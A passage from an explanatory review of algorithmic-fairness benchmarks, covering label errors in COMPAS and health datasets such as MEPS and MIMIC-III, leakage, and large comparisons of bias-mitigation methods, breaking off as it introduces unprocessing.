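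These reassuring results apply to the COMPAS score, which Northpointe set before ProPublica collected the data. They do not extend to a classifier trained on the file, because it learns the inflated rearrest rate. If the extra 998 people resemble the others with new arrests, the error multiplies everyone's odds of rearrest by 3,251/2,253, or about 1.44. A defendant whose true chance is 41 percent would then get a prediction of 50 percent, the usual cut-off. Such a classifier would wrongly flag more people in both racial groups. The error probably matters less for comparisons between mitigation methods, since every method learns from the same rows. But disparities and gains measured on the uncorrected file may differ in size from those on the corrected one.

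The filter that produces the 6,172-row version does not solve the problem. It selects rows by the time between arrest and screening, but the 998 people entered the file because of their screening date.

### Rearrest and reoffending

Even a corrected COMPAS file would measure arrests rather than crime itself. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a critique by computer scientists and criminal justice researchers, argues that this makes COMPAS a poor benchmark. Whether an offence leads to an arrest depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. If these practices differ by race, the errors in the label will too.

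An invented example shows how using arrests to record reoffending can distort a fairness measure. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 400 people in each group reoffend. Police arrest 240 of the reoffenders in group A but only 180 in group B, so the recorded reoffending rates are 24 and 18 percent. A perfect model would flag only the 400 reoffenders in each group. Judged by the arrest records, however, it would wrongly flag 160 of 760 people in A (21 percent) and 220 of 820 in B (27 percent). The measured false positive rates differ by 6 percentage points, although the model makes no mistakes. A mitigation method could remove that gap only by making the model misclassify some people.

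To model such label errors accurately, researchers would need to know how many offences go unrecorded in each group. Bao and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish this for criminal justice data, and they suggest testing how the results change under different assumptions.

The other columns have similar problems. Earlier arrests, a common input, also reflect police behaviour. Bao and colleagues cite a former public defender in New Orleans who said she could infer little about a Black man there from three past arrests, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. The race column treats Hispanic as a race, although official US statistics have traditionally recorded it separately, as an ethnicity. The two-year label also counts arrests after a defendant's case has closed, although a pretrial score is supposed to cover only the period before the case closes.

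Some papers treat the wrong outcome as the favorable one. A positive prediction in COMPAS usually means that the model expects the defendant to reoffend, so it is not a benefit. A member of Bao's team who reviewed papers for leading conferences several times saw experiments that treated a high-risk prediction as the preferred outcome. With the label coded this way, the equal opportunity difference compares between groups how often the model correctly flags people who are later rearrested. It leaves out the false positive rate, which defendants have more reason to care about.

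Even with perfect data, a fairer prediction might not lead to fairer treatment. Judges can ignore a score, and Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges depart from recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Local authorities also decide what counts as high risk. Across risk tools, the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10 to 42 percent. A reduction of a few points in a model's disparity is small compared with these differences.

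### The case for keeping COMPAS

The main reason to keep using COMPAS is to compare results with earlier work. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms of the dataset but still uses it, because the paper improves on a method that its inventors tested on COMPAS. It presents the results only as a technical comparison and warns that the dataset has no reliable record of who actually reoffended. Fabris and colleagues credit COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but see several limits to its continued use as an all-purpose benchmark.

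Comparing algorithms on these datasets is reasonable when a paper claims only that one satisfies a chosen constraint better than another on the same rows. The comparison is weaker support for a claim that an algorithm makes decisions fairer. Bao and colleagues point to research showing that enforcing fairness on labels with group-specific errors can make a model both less accurate and less fair when judged by the true outcomes. The disparity in false positive rates may also be too unstable for a benchmark, since *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports gaps of only 1.8 to 3 percentage points after combining many models.

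Habit also keeps COMPAS in use. Authors who leave out a familiar benchmark risk rejection by reviewers, and the dataset is free and quick to download during a rebuttal period of less than a week. Bao and colleagues prefer well-designed simulations when a paper needs only a technical test. They encourage work with criminal justice specialists and studies of how algorithms behave when their assumptions fail, and they do not want researchers to abandon criminal justice data.

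### The health datasets

Fairness researchers have paid less attention to health data, and no single dataset dominates as Adult does. The table below lists four sources. MEPS is the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an annual US government survey of families, medical providers and employers. MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care.

| Dataset | Origin | Rows | Label | Usual protected attributes |
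|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, Panel 19 | US household survey, 2015 | 15,830 | High use of medical care | Race |
| Diabetes | 130 US hospitals, ten years of records | 101,766 | Return to hospital after discharge | Race, sex, age |
| UCI heart disease | Cleveland patients, 1980s | 303 | Presence of heart disease | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III, one selection | Intensive care in a Boston hospital, 2001–2012 | 26,170 | Death or a long stay | Sex, age, race |

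The diabetes dataset is large, but researchers use it in different forms. In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) tested mitigation methods on health data. They kept 73,450 rows after cleaning and compared Caucasian patients with everyone else. They describe the label as readmission in one place and as having diabetes in another, but only readmission makes sense because all the patients in the dataset have diabetes.

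The UCI heart disease data come from four hospitals, but most researchers use only the 303 patients from Cleveland. Only 25 of the 97 women in this group had heart disease. A random test set of 30 percent would include seven or eight of those 25, so changing the prediction for one of them would move the true positive rate for women by about 13 percentage points.

MIMIC-III is a hospital database of about 50,000 intensive care patients, from which each research team builds its own table. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) used each patient's first stay in intensive care, leaving out stays shorter than 12 hours or longer than ten days, and made predictions 24 hours after admission to hospital. The remaining 26,170 patients had four labels: a stay of more than three days, a stay of more than seven, death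 in intensive care and death in hospital. Most racial groups had so few recorded outcomes that the researchers merged them, leaving only "White" and "Other". Two papers that report results on MIMIC-III may therefore have used different patients, labels and groups.

### Use of care and need for care

The usual MEPS label counts a person as having high use if their visits to doctors' offices and outpatient clinics, emergency visits, nights in hospital and home health visits add up to ten or more in a year. AIF 360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, has a tutorial in which a model predicts this label and an app uses the predictions to choose people for care management, which is extra support for patients with complex needs. The tutorial tries to reduce the racial disparity with reweighing, the prejudice remover and the disparate impact remover.

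Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 how serious the difference can be between needing care and receiving it. They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for care management, which is meant for people who need it. The algorithm ranked patients by their predicted medical costs. The team had risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with medical records showing how ill they were, according to *Research Insights*, a research summary from the US health policy foundation NIHCM.

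Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a model that accurately predicted costs underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Adding information about patients' health to the prediction target also reduced the bias considerably.

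Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same pattern in MEPS. Black respondents had lower medical spending despite worse health on most measures, and care management models trained on these data inherited the bias. The standard label counts visits instead of dollars but has a similar weakness, because people with poor insurance or no nearby doctor make fewer visits than they need.

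Fairness measures cannot detect this problem. Suppose 200 people in each of two groups of 1,000 need extra care. In group A, 160 of them have ten or more visits, but in group B only 100 do. A model that predicts the label perfectly has an equal opportunity difference of zero, yet it misses 40 people in A who need extra care and 100 in B. Enforcing demographic parity would help by selecting 60 more people from B, but the model would choose them by predicted visits, so they might not be the sickest people it had missed.

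Changing the label may work better. *Algorithmic Selection of Patients for Case Management* (2021) used MEPS to predict whether a person would have a hospital stay or at least two emergency visits. Using this label almost eliminated the racial disparity, and the selected patients were much sicker than average. The new label still partly reflects how people use care, since some go to an emergency room because they have no regular doctor. But the result suggests that the choice of label causes part of the disparity researchers try to remove from MEPS models.

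### How the visit counts leak the label

The MEPS label can cause a second problem, called leakage. AHRQ, the US agency that runs the survey, includes the visit counts in its public files, such as the number of visits to doctors' offices in 2015 (column OBTOTV15). If researchers leave these counts among the inputs, a model can add them up and recover the label. The model would look almost perfect in tests but would be useless for real predictions, because nobody knows next year's visit counts in advance.

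Leakage also distorts the fairness results. A model that recovers the label exactly has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so its equalized odds difference is zero before any mitigation. Its demographic parity difference equals the gap in base rates, and any method that reduces this gap must replace correct predictions with wrong ones. A paper with this mistake could report that the baseline already satisfied equalized odds and that mitigation for demographic parity greatly reduced accuracy.

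Partial leakage is harder to notice. The office visit count alone would still identify everyone with ten or more office visits, and medical spending in the same year also reveals much of the label. Narla avoided the problem by using a documented list of 41 inputs that excludes the visit counts.

### Mitigation on clinical risk models

Pfohl and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of mitigation on medical records. Besides MIMIC-III, they used data on 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals and more than 8 million from an insurance database. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute. For each one they trained neural networks to minimize

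prediction error + λ × disparity

where λ sets how heavily the training penalizes disparity. They tried ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10 and six ways of measuring the disparity, based on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Unlike the measures in most of this research, theirs compared the models' predicted risks and did not depend on a cut-off.

The penalties usually reduced the disparity they targeted, but they made predictions worse within almost every group. Penalties for unequal error rates nearly always made predictions worse for every group, and more so as λ increased. Mitigation therefore often narrowed gaps without improving predictions for the group that started out worse off. In one case, predicting readmission at Stanford, a strong equal opportunity penalty raised the disparity it was meant to reduce between men and women, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

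One exception was a demographic parity penalty that improved the readmission predictions for Black patients, raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. The gain is hard to judge because only about 45 Black patients in the test set would have returned to hospital, and an AUROC based on so few cases has a standard error of about 0.045. Comparing two models on the same patients is somewhat more precise than this figure suggests, but an improvement of 0.03 could still easily be due to chance.

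Pfohl and colleagues noted that using a penalty to enforce fairness may exaggerate the drawbacks of fairness, and that a strict constraint might work better. Later results are a little more favourable to mitigation. Criscuolo and colleagues tested 12 methods with six kinds of model on seven health datasets: the 130-hospital diabetes data and six much smaller datasets on diabetes in women, stroke, sepsis, AIDS, heart attacks and Alzheimer's disease. Some datasets had several protected attributes, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute and 792 experiments. The researchers counted how many of 11 fairness measures each model satisfied before and after mitigation.

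The two groups were compared by difference and by ratio, and a result counted as fair if it was within 0.15 of perfect equality on the scale used. The ratio test therefore accepts ratios between 0.74 and 1.35, which is more lenient than the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The difference test is even easier to pass when the outcome is rare. A stroke model that flagged 2 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other would pass it, even though one rate is three times the other.

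The table gives some of their results. Optimized pre-processing randomly changes attributes and labels, within set limits, before training. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, sex | Optimized pre-processing | 0.837 → 0.714 | 0.740 → 0.539 |
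| Alzheimer's, sex | Prejudice remover | 0.837 → 0.828 | 0.740 → 0.749 |
| Heart attack, sex | Optimized pre-processing | 0.994 → 0.946 | 0.963 → 0.519 |
| AIDS, race | Equalized odds processor | 0.886 → 0.844 | 0.729 → 0.636 |

In the AIDS example, the number of fairness measures satisfied under the subtraction test rose from 5 to 10, and accuracy fell by about four points. In the heart attack example, optimized pre-processing raised the number to 9, from between 4 and 6, and accuracy fell by less than five points. More worryingly, the share of deaths that the model predicted fell from 95.9 to 35.8 percent. Missing most of the deaths had little effect on accuracy because only 8 percent of these patients died. A hospital that looked only at accuracy and the number of fairness measures satisfied might adopt a model that misses almost two thirds of the patients who die.

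Criscuolo and colleagues also found that models trained on the large diabetes dataset satisfied between 9 and 11 measures without any mitigation. They attribute this to the two outcomes being almost equally common in the dataset. A simpler explanation is that the models learned too little to treat the groups very differently. The best model was right 61.6 percent of the time, while always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 57 percent of the time.

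Across all the datasets, the methods that Criscuolo and colleagues ranked highest for fairness were optimized pre-processing, the prejudice remover and the equalized odds processor. These methods typically lowered accuracy and F1 by about 0.1. But few differences between methods were statistically significant, and the methods did not all run on the same data. Optimized pre-processing used only the five attributes most closely related to the label. LFR, which ranked first among the pre-training methods on accuracy, initially performed very poorly, so the researchers gave it a balanced subset of about 1,000 rows and adjusted its settings, while most other methods kept their defaults. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that any of these methods is better than another.

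### Repeated splits in health research

Few of these health results come from repeated splits of the data. Pfohl and colleagues trained ten models for each experiment on the Stanford and MIMIC data, but tested all ten on the same 10 percent of patients. Their error margins therefore reflect variation in the training data but not in the choice of test patients. For the insurance database, they used one split and reported no error margins. Narla used a single seed for every dataset, including MEPS. In 2025, Simson and colleagues tested seven methods more thoroughly, using five splits of each dataset in a collection that includes MEPS.

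Criscuolo and colleagues divided each dataset into five or ten parts and used each part once as the test set, so every patient contributed to the results. They did not repeat this with a different division, because they expected little benefit and lacked the computing resources. In the Alzheimer's example, the baseline model satisfied all 11 fairness measures on average, but only 5 once the researchers accounted for variation between the parts.

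The sepsis data show why the results can vary so much. Of 878 patients, about 350 were women, and about 14 of the women died. If the data were split into five parts, each test set would contain about three of those deaths, so changing one prediction would shift the true positive rate for women by about a third. The equalized odds processor often failed with a division by zero on data like these, so the researchers had to reduce the number of parts until it worked.

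## What large comparisons of mitigation methods found

Most papers on bias mitigation introduce a method and compare it with a few older ones on two or three datasets. Each uses its own preprocessing, base models and measures, so readers cannot simply pool the results. Recent work on prompting language models has a similar weakness. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* notes that an earlier study compared several prompting strategies with each other but not with established methods. Larger comparisons test many methods under one protocol, which better shows how often mitigation reduces disparity, by how much, and with what loss of accuracy.

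### Seventeen methods on five datasets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods (12 if versions of the same method are counted once) on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS. Three of the datasets had two protected attributes each and the other two had one, which gave eight tasks. One task groups German Credit borrowers by the miscoded sex column.

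For each task, the researchers trained three standard models with default settings and four neural networks. Comparisons that adjust for the base model can lead to different conclusions about mitigation. The researchers ran every combination 50 times, each time randomly assigning 70 percent of the rows to the training set, and checked whether the average disparity differed significantly from that of the unmitigated models.

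| Measure | Cases in which mitigation significantly reduced disparity |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 59% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 52% |
| Average odds difference (mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates) | 50% |
| Error rate difference (gap in the share of wrong predictions) | 24% |

On average, mitigation detectably reduced bias in 46 percent of cases. The other 54 percent include both cases where bias increased and cases where the change was too small to detect in 50 runs. The average gives equal weight to four measures, including the error rate difference, which these methods do not target and which tended to rise when the other three fell. Without that measure, mitigation detectably reduced bias in 54 percent of cases on average.

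Accuracy fell significantly in 66 percent of cases. Across 11 measures of predictive performance, an average of 53 percent of cases showed a significant decline. Chen and colleagues classed most of these declines as large, meaning at least 0.8 standard deviations of the variation between runs, which can be a small amount in practice. Adult's test sets had about 13,600 people, so accuracy would vary by roughly 0.3 percentage points between splits, and a "large" decline could be a quarter of a point. On German Credit, with 300 test rows, the minimum "large" decline would be about two points.

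The researchers used a benchmark called Fairea to judge whether a gain in fairness justified the loss of accuracy. Fairea replaces a random share of the baseline's predictions with the more common label, which shrinks the gap between groups but makes the predictions less accurate. In the loan example, replacing 40 percent of the decisions with approvals would reduce the demographic parity difference from 0.15 to 0.09 and accuracy from 68.0 to 66.4 percent. A method that reached 0.09 with accuracy below 66.4 percent would be worse than random replacement.

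Reweighing did best on this test, either beating random replacement or improving both fairness and accuracy in 77 percent of runs. The worst method was a version of calibrated equalized odds, which changes some predictions at random to bring error rates closer together while keeping the scores calibrated. It succeeded in 13 percent of runs and made both fairness and accuracy worse in 68 percent.

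Across all methods, 25 percent of runs were both less accurate and less fair than the baseline. The researchers compared single runs with the average of many baseline runs. A method with no effect would give results scattered around that average, and about a quarter of them would look worse on both measures if the variations in accuracy and fairness were unrelated. The differences between methods are more informative. Reweighing was worse on both measures in 12 percent of its runs, compared with 68 percent for the worst method.

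### The best method changes with the dataset

Chen and colleagues also counted how often each method gave the best trade-off between fairness and performance, allowing ties for first place. The table shows five of the 17 methods. Fairway removes ambiguous training rows and then searches for model settings that balance accuracy and fairness.

| Task | Fairway | Disparate impact remover | Optimized pre-processing | Meta fair algorithm (selection rate version) | Calibrated equalized odds (false negative version) |
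|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 15% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Adult, race | 9% | 46% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| COMPAS, sex | 20% | 50% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| COMPAS, race | 66% | 34% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| German Credit, sex | 61% | 32% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| German Credit, age | 25% | 34% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 22% | 0% | Not tested | 7% | 57% |
| MEPS, race | 18% | 14% | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
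| All tasks | 30% | 27% | 20% | 17% | 7% |

Fairway ranked first most often, but in only 30 percent of comparisons. Optimized pre-processing was excellent on COMPAS but never the best on Adult or German Credit, so a researcher who tested it only on COMPAS could accurately report that it beat nearly every other method. Calibrated equalized odds did badly overall, but one version of it ranked first most often on Bank Marketing.

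Rankings also depend on the fairness measure. The re-encoding method LFR ranked first of the 17 on demographic parity difference and fifteenth on error rate difference. It reduced disparity in 71 percent of cases, more often than any other method, but caused a large drop in predictive performance in 89 percent.

In the same year, Islam and colleagues compared 18 variants of 13 methods on three datasets and likewise found none that suited every purpose. However, most methods gave stable results when trained on different rows of the same dataset. A method can therefore give consistent results on one dataset and still rank differently on another.

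In *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues tested ordinary engineering steps, such as rescaling attributes, filling in missing values and balancing the two classes, as less resource-intensive alternatives to specialized mitigation methods. In 5,940 training runs, the effects again varied with the dataset, and also with the configuration. Mutation testing, which alters the data slightly to check that a model's predictions are consistent, helped most with classifiers on recidivism, finance and crime data. Rescaling worked best for clustering, which sorts people into groups without using labels.

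### FairGround

Simson and colleagues tested mitigation on a much wider range of data in 2025. Their collection, FairGround, has 44 tabular datasets, each with between 118 and 3.2 million rows. Many of these overlap, including four versions of Bank Marketing, four of German Credit, three of COMPAS and ten files from Folktables. Counting each source once leaves 22, three of them synthetic.

The researchers combined each dataset with its available protected attributes, alone or together, which gave 136 scenarios. In each scenario they trained an unmitigated logistic regression and applied seven mitigation methods:

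- LFR and the disparate impact remover, which change the training data
- adversarial debiasing, the meta fair algorithm, a simplified version of Agarwal and colleagues' method, and GerryFair, which looks for unfairness across many overlapping subgroups during training
- group-specific cut-offs, applied after training

They repeated everything with five seeds, each with its own split, which gave 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models. To let every method run on every dataset, they converted all attributes to numbers and reduced each protected attribute to a majority and a minority group. For the last method, it is unclear which method they used, because the text attributes it to Hardt and colleagues but one table labels it calibrated equalized odds, the method that did so badly in the 2022 comparison.

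Disparities ranged from 0 to 1, and balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, ranged from about 0.2 to 1.0. Improvements in fairness often came with worse predictions. But in many cases the methods changed a score by no more than 0.01, and Simson and colleagues call them ineffective in those cases.

That description may be too harsh where there was little disparity to begin with. A method that always removes 30 percent of the disparity would reduce a difference of 0.30 to 0.21, a clear gain. It would reduce a difference of 0.03 to 0.021, and that change of 0.009 falls within the 0.01 limit even though the method is equally effective in both cases.

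No method consistently ranked first. LFR, adversarial debiasing and the tested version of Agarwal and colleagues' method tended to rank well, but their positions changed considerably between scenarios, and LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Adversarial debiasing ranked well in this comparison but near the bottom for equal opportunity in the 2022 comparison. The two studies used different datasets, base models and competing methods, so even a large comparison's ranking may not hold in another study.

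The choice of datasets can also make a method look useless. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit alone, three of the seven methods never came first on either fairness measure. Across the full collection, every method came first on at least one dataset. (The formula printed for one of these measures, equalized odds difference, compares only true positive rates, which makes it the equal opportunity difference.)

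To learn which dataset properties explained the results, Simson and colleagues then trained a random forest for each method to predict how much the method would change each score. The predictors included the number of rows, the base rates and the share of missing values. One property, how accurately the other columns revealed the protected attribute, mattered for every method when they predicted the change in error-rate fairness.

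A model that isn't given a person's sex can still infer it from occupation or marital status. If the other columns reveal little about the group, a method has less to remove. The difference in base rates between groups mattered a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others. For adversarial debiasing, the types of column mattered more, such as the share of yes-or-no attributes.

These explanations are tentative. The 136 scenarios come from only 22 sources, so a random forest might identify a dataset from its size and number of columns and base its prediction on how the method had already performed on it. The analysis also shows which properties helped predict the result, but not whether changing them would change the result. Simson and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrative rather than as a definitive benchmark.

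FairGround's main purpose is to make later comparisons easier. Its software downloads each dataset, prepares it in a documented way and provides standard splits. Two research teams can then train and test on the same rows, so a difference between their results is more likely to come from the methods. A method might still do well by chance because it happens to suit the standard split.

The researchers also selected eight smaller collections for people who cannot run all 136 scenarios. For the two main ones, they used a program that starts with the scenario whose results correlate least with the others, then repeatedly adds the one that correlates least with those already chosen. One collection has five scenarios and the other has 22. The remaining collections apply further limits, such as permissive licences or no more than one dataset per country.

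This procedure avoids filling a benchmark with datasets on which the same methods do best. It may also select unreliable datasets, because noisy results correlate weakly with results on other datasets. The second dataset it selected was the Cleveland heart disease data, which include only 25 women with the disease. Mitigation results on that dataset may look distinctive partly because they are mostly noise.

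### Who gains and who loses

A smaller gap between groups can mean better treatment for one group, worse treatment for the other, or both. In research on images and text, mitigation has often reduced gaps by making predictions worse for everyone, which critics call levelling down. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens with tabular data. The study paired the eight tasks from the 2022 comparison with four base models, giving 32 combinations, and ran each of eight methods on 20 random splits.

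Mitigation significantly raised the share of the disadvantaged group that received the favourable prediction in 64 percent of the 256 tests and lowered it in 3 percent. It lowered the advantaged group's share in 52 percent and raised it in 7 percent. The true positive rate rose for the disadvantaged group in 55 percent of tests and fell for the advantaged group in 51 percent.

The changes were moderate. Before mitigation, the average rate of favourable predictions was 48.9 percent in the advantaged group and 34.8 percent in the disadvantaged group. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for seven of the methods.

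| Method | What it does | Favourable predictions, advantaged | Favourable predictions, disadvantaged | True positive rate, advantaged | True positive rate, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a model that guesses the group | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Reweighing | Changes how much each row counts | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Equalized odds processor | Adjusts decisions to match error rates | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
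| FairSMOTE | Adds synthetic rows and drops suspect labels | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |
| LTDD | Removes the biased part of each attribute | −3.3 | +3.1 | −4.4 | +4.4 |
| MAAT | Combines a fair model with an accurate one | −2.5 | +3.1 | −4.3 | +3.5 |
| FairMask | Replaces the recorded group with a predicted one | −1.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.5 |

Reweighing narrowed the average gap in favourable predictions by 7.9 points, from 14.1 to about 6, while FairMask narrowed it by only 2.9. The eighth method, MirrorFair, combines the original model with one trained on an altered copy of the data. It raised the disadvantaged group's rate in 28 of the 32 combinations, more often than any other method.

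The gains and losses in this trade-off do not have to cancel out, although Chen and colleagues call it zero-sum. The table gives rates, so the same change affects more people in a larger group. If reweighing had its average effect on the lender in the loan example, group A would lose about 26 approvals and group B would gain about 14. With FairSMOTE, A would lose about 16 and B would gain about 20. MirrorFair increased the overall share of favourable predictions by 2.3 points on average.

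The researchers also report that larger reductions in disparity were correlated with larger losses for the advantaged group and larger gains for the disadvantaged group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated the disparity from the same rates they used to measure those losses and gains, so some correlation follows from the arithmetic.

The disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 61 percent of the tests, so some of the additional favourable predictions were wrong. An applicant who receives a loan and then defaults may be worse off than one the lender refused. A group can receive more favourable predictions while the model becomes less accurate about its members, which helps to reconcile the result with Pfohl and colleagues' finding that mitigation made clinical predictions worse within almost every group.

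When two protected attributes were considered together, the benefits went mainly to the least advantaged groups. The researchers divided people into four groups, such as white men and non-white women, and ran seven methods on 12 combinations of data and model. The least advantaged group's rate of favourable predictions rose significantly in 57 of 84 tests and fell in 4. The most advantaged group's rate fell in 41 and rose in 15. The second most advantaged group's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25, depending heavily on the method and the data.

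Chen and colleagues then tried to help the disadvantaged group without making the advantaged group worse off. They used MirrorFair's predictions for the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, this raised the advantaged group's rate in 19 of the 32 combinations and did not significantly change accuracy in 28.

The drawback is that the demographic parity difference was significantly larger than with ordinary MirrorFair in 16 combinations and smaller in only one. The overall share of favourable predictions also rose by about one percentage point, which for a lender means about ten more loans per 1,000 applicants. A bank may be able to afford these, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not make the equivalent extra hires.

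### Whether methods work better where disparity is large

The 2022 figure of 46 percent and the many tiny changes in FairGround may mean that mitigation often achieves little, or that many models had little disparity to remove. Narla's counts for group-specific thresholds, given earlier, support the second explanation. The demographic parity difference fell in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started above 0.2, but rose in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05.

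The first count is less reliable because five of the 14 combinations use the same law school data. Narla corrects for this and gets 6 out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which of the two law school pipelines he keeps. Each of the five failures became a success when he changed how he measured disparity or how he chose the thresholds.

| Model and data | Reported change | Change after the check | Check |
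|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 | Drop groups with fewer than 30 test rows |
| Random forest, COMPAS | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 | Drop groups with fewer than 30 test rows |
| Logistic regression, Folktables | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 | Drop groups with fewer than 30 test rows |
| Gradient boosting, Folktables | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 | Drop groups with fewer than 30 test rows |
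| Random forest, pupils' maths results | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 | Choose thresholds on held-out rows |

In the second check, Narla set aside a quarter of the training rows for choosing thresholds. He had previously chosen them on the same rows he used to train the models. Random forests fit their training rows almost perfectly, so their scores on those rows are a poor guide to their scores for new people. With the change, the random forest's failure on the pupil data disappeared, as did a similar failure on MEPS, where the starting disparity was below 0.1.

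Both checks are reasonable, but together they do not show that a single procedure succeeded in all 14 cases. Excluding small groups gives 13 successes out of 14. Holding out rows helped the random forests but reduced the improvements for all four of the other models Narla tested this way. He also applied the checks after seeing which cases had failed.

The study also uses one split per dataset, which Friedler and colleagues had found insufficient. Narla re-ran the whole analysis and got identical numbers, but used the same seed, so the match shows only that the code is reproducible.

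Another split is unlikely to reverse the result on the law school data. That dataset has 18,692 rows, and mitigation reduced disparities from about 0.33–0.35 to 0.01–0.03. The risk is greater for the maths data, which cover only 395 pupils. If a fifth of them were in the test set, as in the COMPAS and Folktables experiments, a single changed prediction would move the rate for boys or girls by about 2.5 percentage points.

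The evidence that mitigation harms models with little disparity is much weaker. All four cases come from two lending datasets. The difference rose after mitigation in three of them, but one of those increases was only from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two, both for agricultural loans, were from 0.005 to 0.016 and from 0.009 to 0.031.

These increases may not come from the fairness constraint. In the second agricultural case, Narla's method also raised the share of loans that the model flagged as likely defaults from about 2 percent to between 16 and 19 percent. Random variation in a group's rate is about 2.7 times as large at 17 percent as at 2 percent, so the measured gap would tend to grow even if the model treated every group alike. A disparity that starts near zero can also rise much more than it can fall.

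Narla's results for equalized odds are similar to those for demographic parity. When he applied the equalized odds constraint, the equalized odds difference fell in 12 of the 14 combinations where it began above 0.2. It rose in five of the six where it began below 0.05, including all three models of the Taiwanese credit card data. The tiny groups in COMPAS and Folktables affect these figures too.

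Large reductions in bias sometimes came with large losses of accuracy. In one of the law school pipelines, three models reduced the demographic parity difference by 96 or 97 percent. Accuracy fell by 15 to 16 percentage points for two of them but by only one point for the random forest. On COMPAS and Folktables, no model lost more than 3.5 points. Some of these losses come from the change in cut-off that accompanied mitigation, because choosing cut-offs for balanced accuracy can by itself reduce ordinary accuracy on data where most people pass.

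On balance, the evidence suggests that mitigation works better where the starting disparity is large, but the choice of method also matters. In the 2022 comparison, reweighing did far better than calibrated equalized odds, even though both were applied to the same tasks and base models and so started from the same disparities.

A better test would compare the percentage reduction in disparity across different starting levels of disparity, using many data splits and a minimum group size. FairGround has enough scenarios for a first attempt, but Simson and colleagues did not break down their results by starting disparity.

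## Whether mitigation methods beat a properly tuned baseline

The large comparisons mostly measured mitigation against models with default settings. Narla, for instance, tuned none of his models. Papers that introduce a new method usually go further and claim that it beats older methods, such as post-processing, which uses a separate cut-off for each group. The reported numbers may be correct, but the advantage may come from something other than the new method.

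### How a comparison can create the advantage

Part of a new method's advantage in accuracy may come from a stronger underlying model, as when it trains gradient-boosted trees and the older method adjusts a logistic regression. The methods may also leave different levels of disparity. Researchers usually set post-processing to equalize error rates exactly, whereas most methods that change the data or the training leave some gap and so lose less accuracy. Researchers may also try fifty settings for their own method and one for the baseline. Their advantage grows if they pick the winning setting by its test results.

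The loan example from the first section shows how much the model and the constraint can matter. In that example, 400 of group A's 600 applicants and 240 of group B's 400 were creditworthy. Post-processing gave the lender's old model equal error rates and an accuracy of 70.4 percent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a paper introduces a method that trains boosted trees with a fairness penalty.

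| Classifier | Approvals in A (creditworthy / others) | Approvals in B (creditworthy / others) | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, post-processed to exact equality | 260 / 40 | 156 / 32 | 70.4% | 0 |
| New method, as published | 320 / 50 | 180 / 40 | 77.0% | 0.05 |
| New method, unprocessed | 330 / 55 | 168 / 24 | 77.9% | 0.125 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 330 / 50 | 168 / 24 | 78.4% | 0.125 |
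| Ordinary boosted trees, post-processed to a gap of 0.05 | 330 / 50 | 186 / 48 | 77.8% | 0.05 |
| Ordinary boosted trees, post-processed to exact equality | 280 / 30 | 168 / 24 | 75.4% | 0 |

Post-processing is 0.8 points more accurate than the new method when both use similar models and are allowed the same fairness gap. The new method's apparent 6.6-point lead comes from comparing it with an old model post-processed more strictly. Replacing that model with ordinary boosted trees, post-processed just as strictly, raises accuracy by 5.0 points, and allowing the trees the same gap as the new method adds another 2.4.

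### Unprocessing

Researchers often can't tell which ordinary model would be a fair match for someone else's method. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, proposed a way around this. They write post-processing as a search for one cut-off per group, t(A) and t(B):

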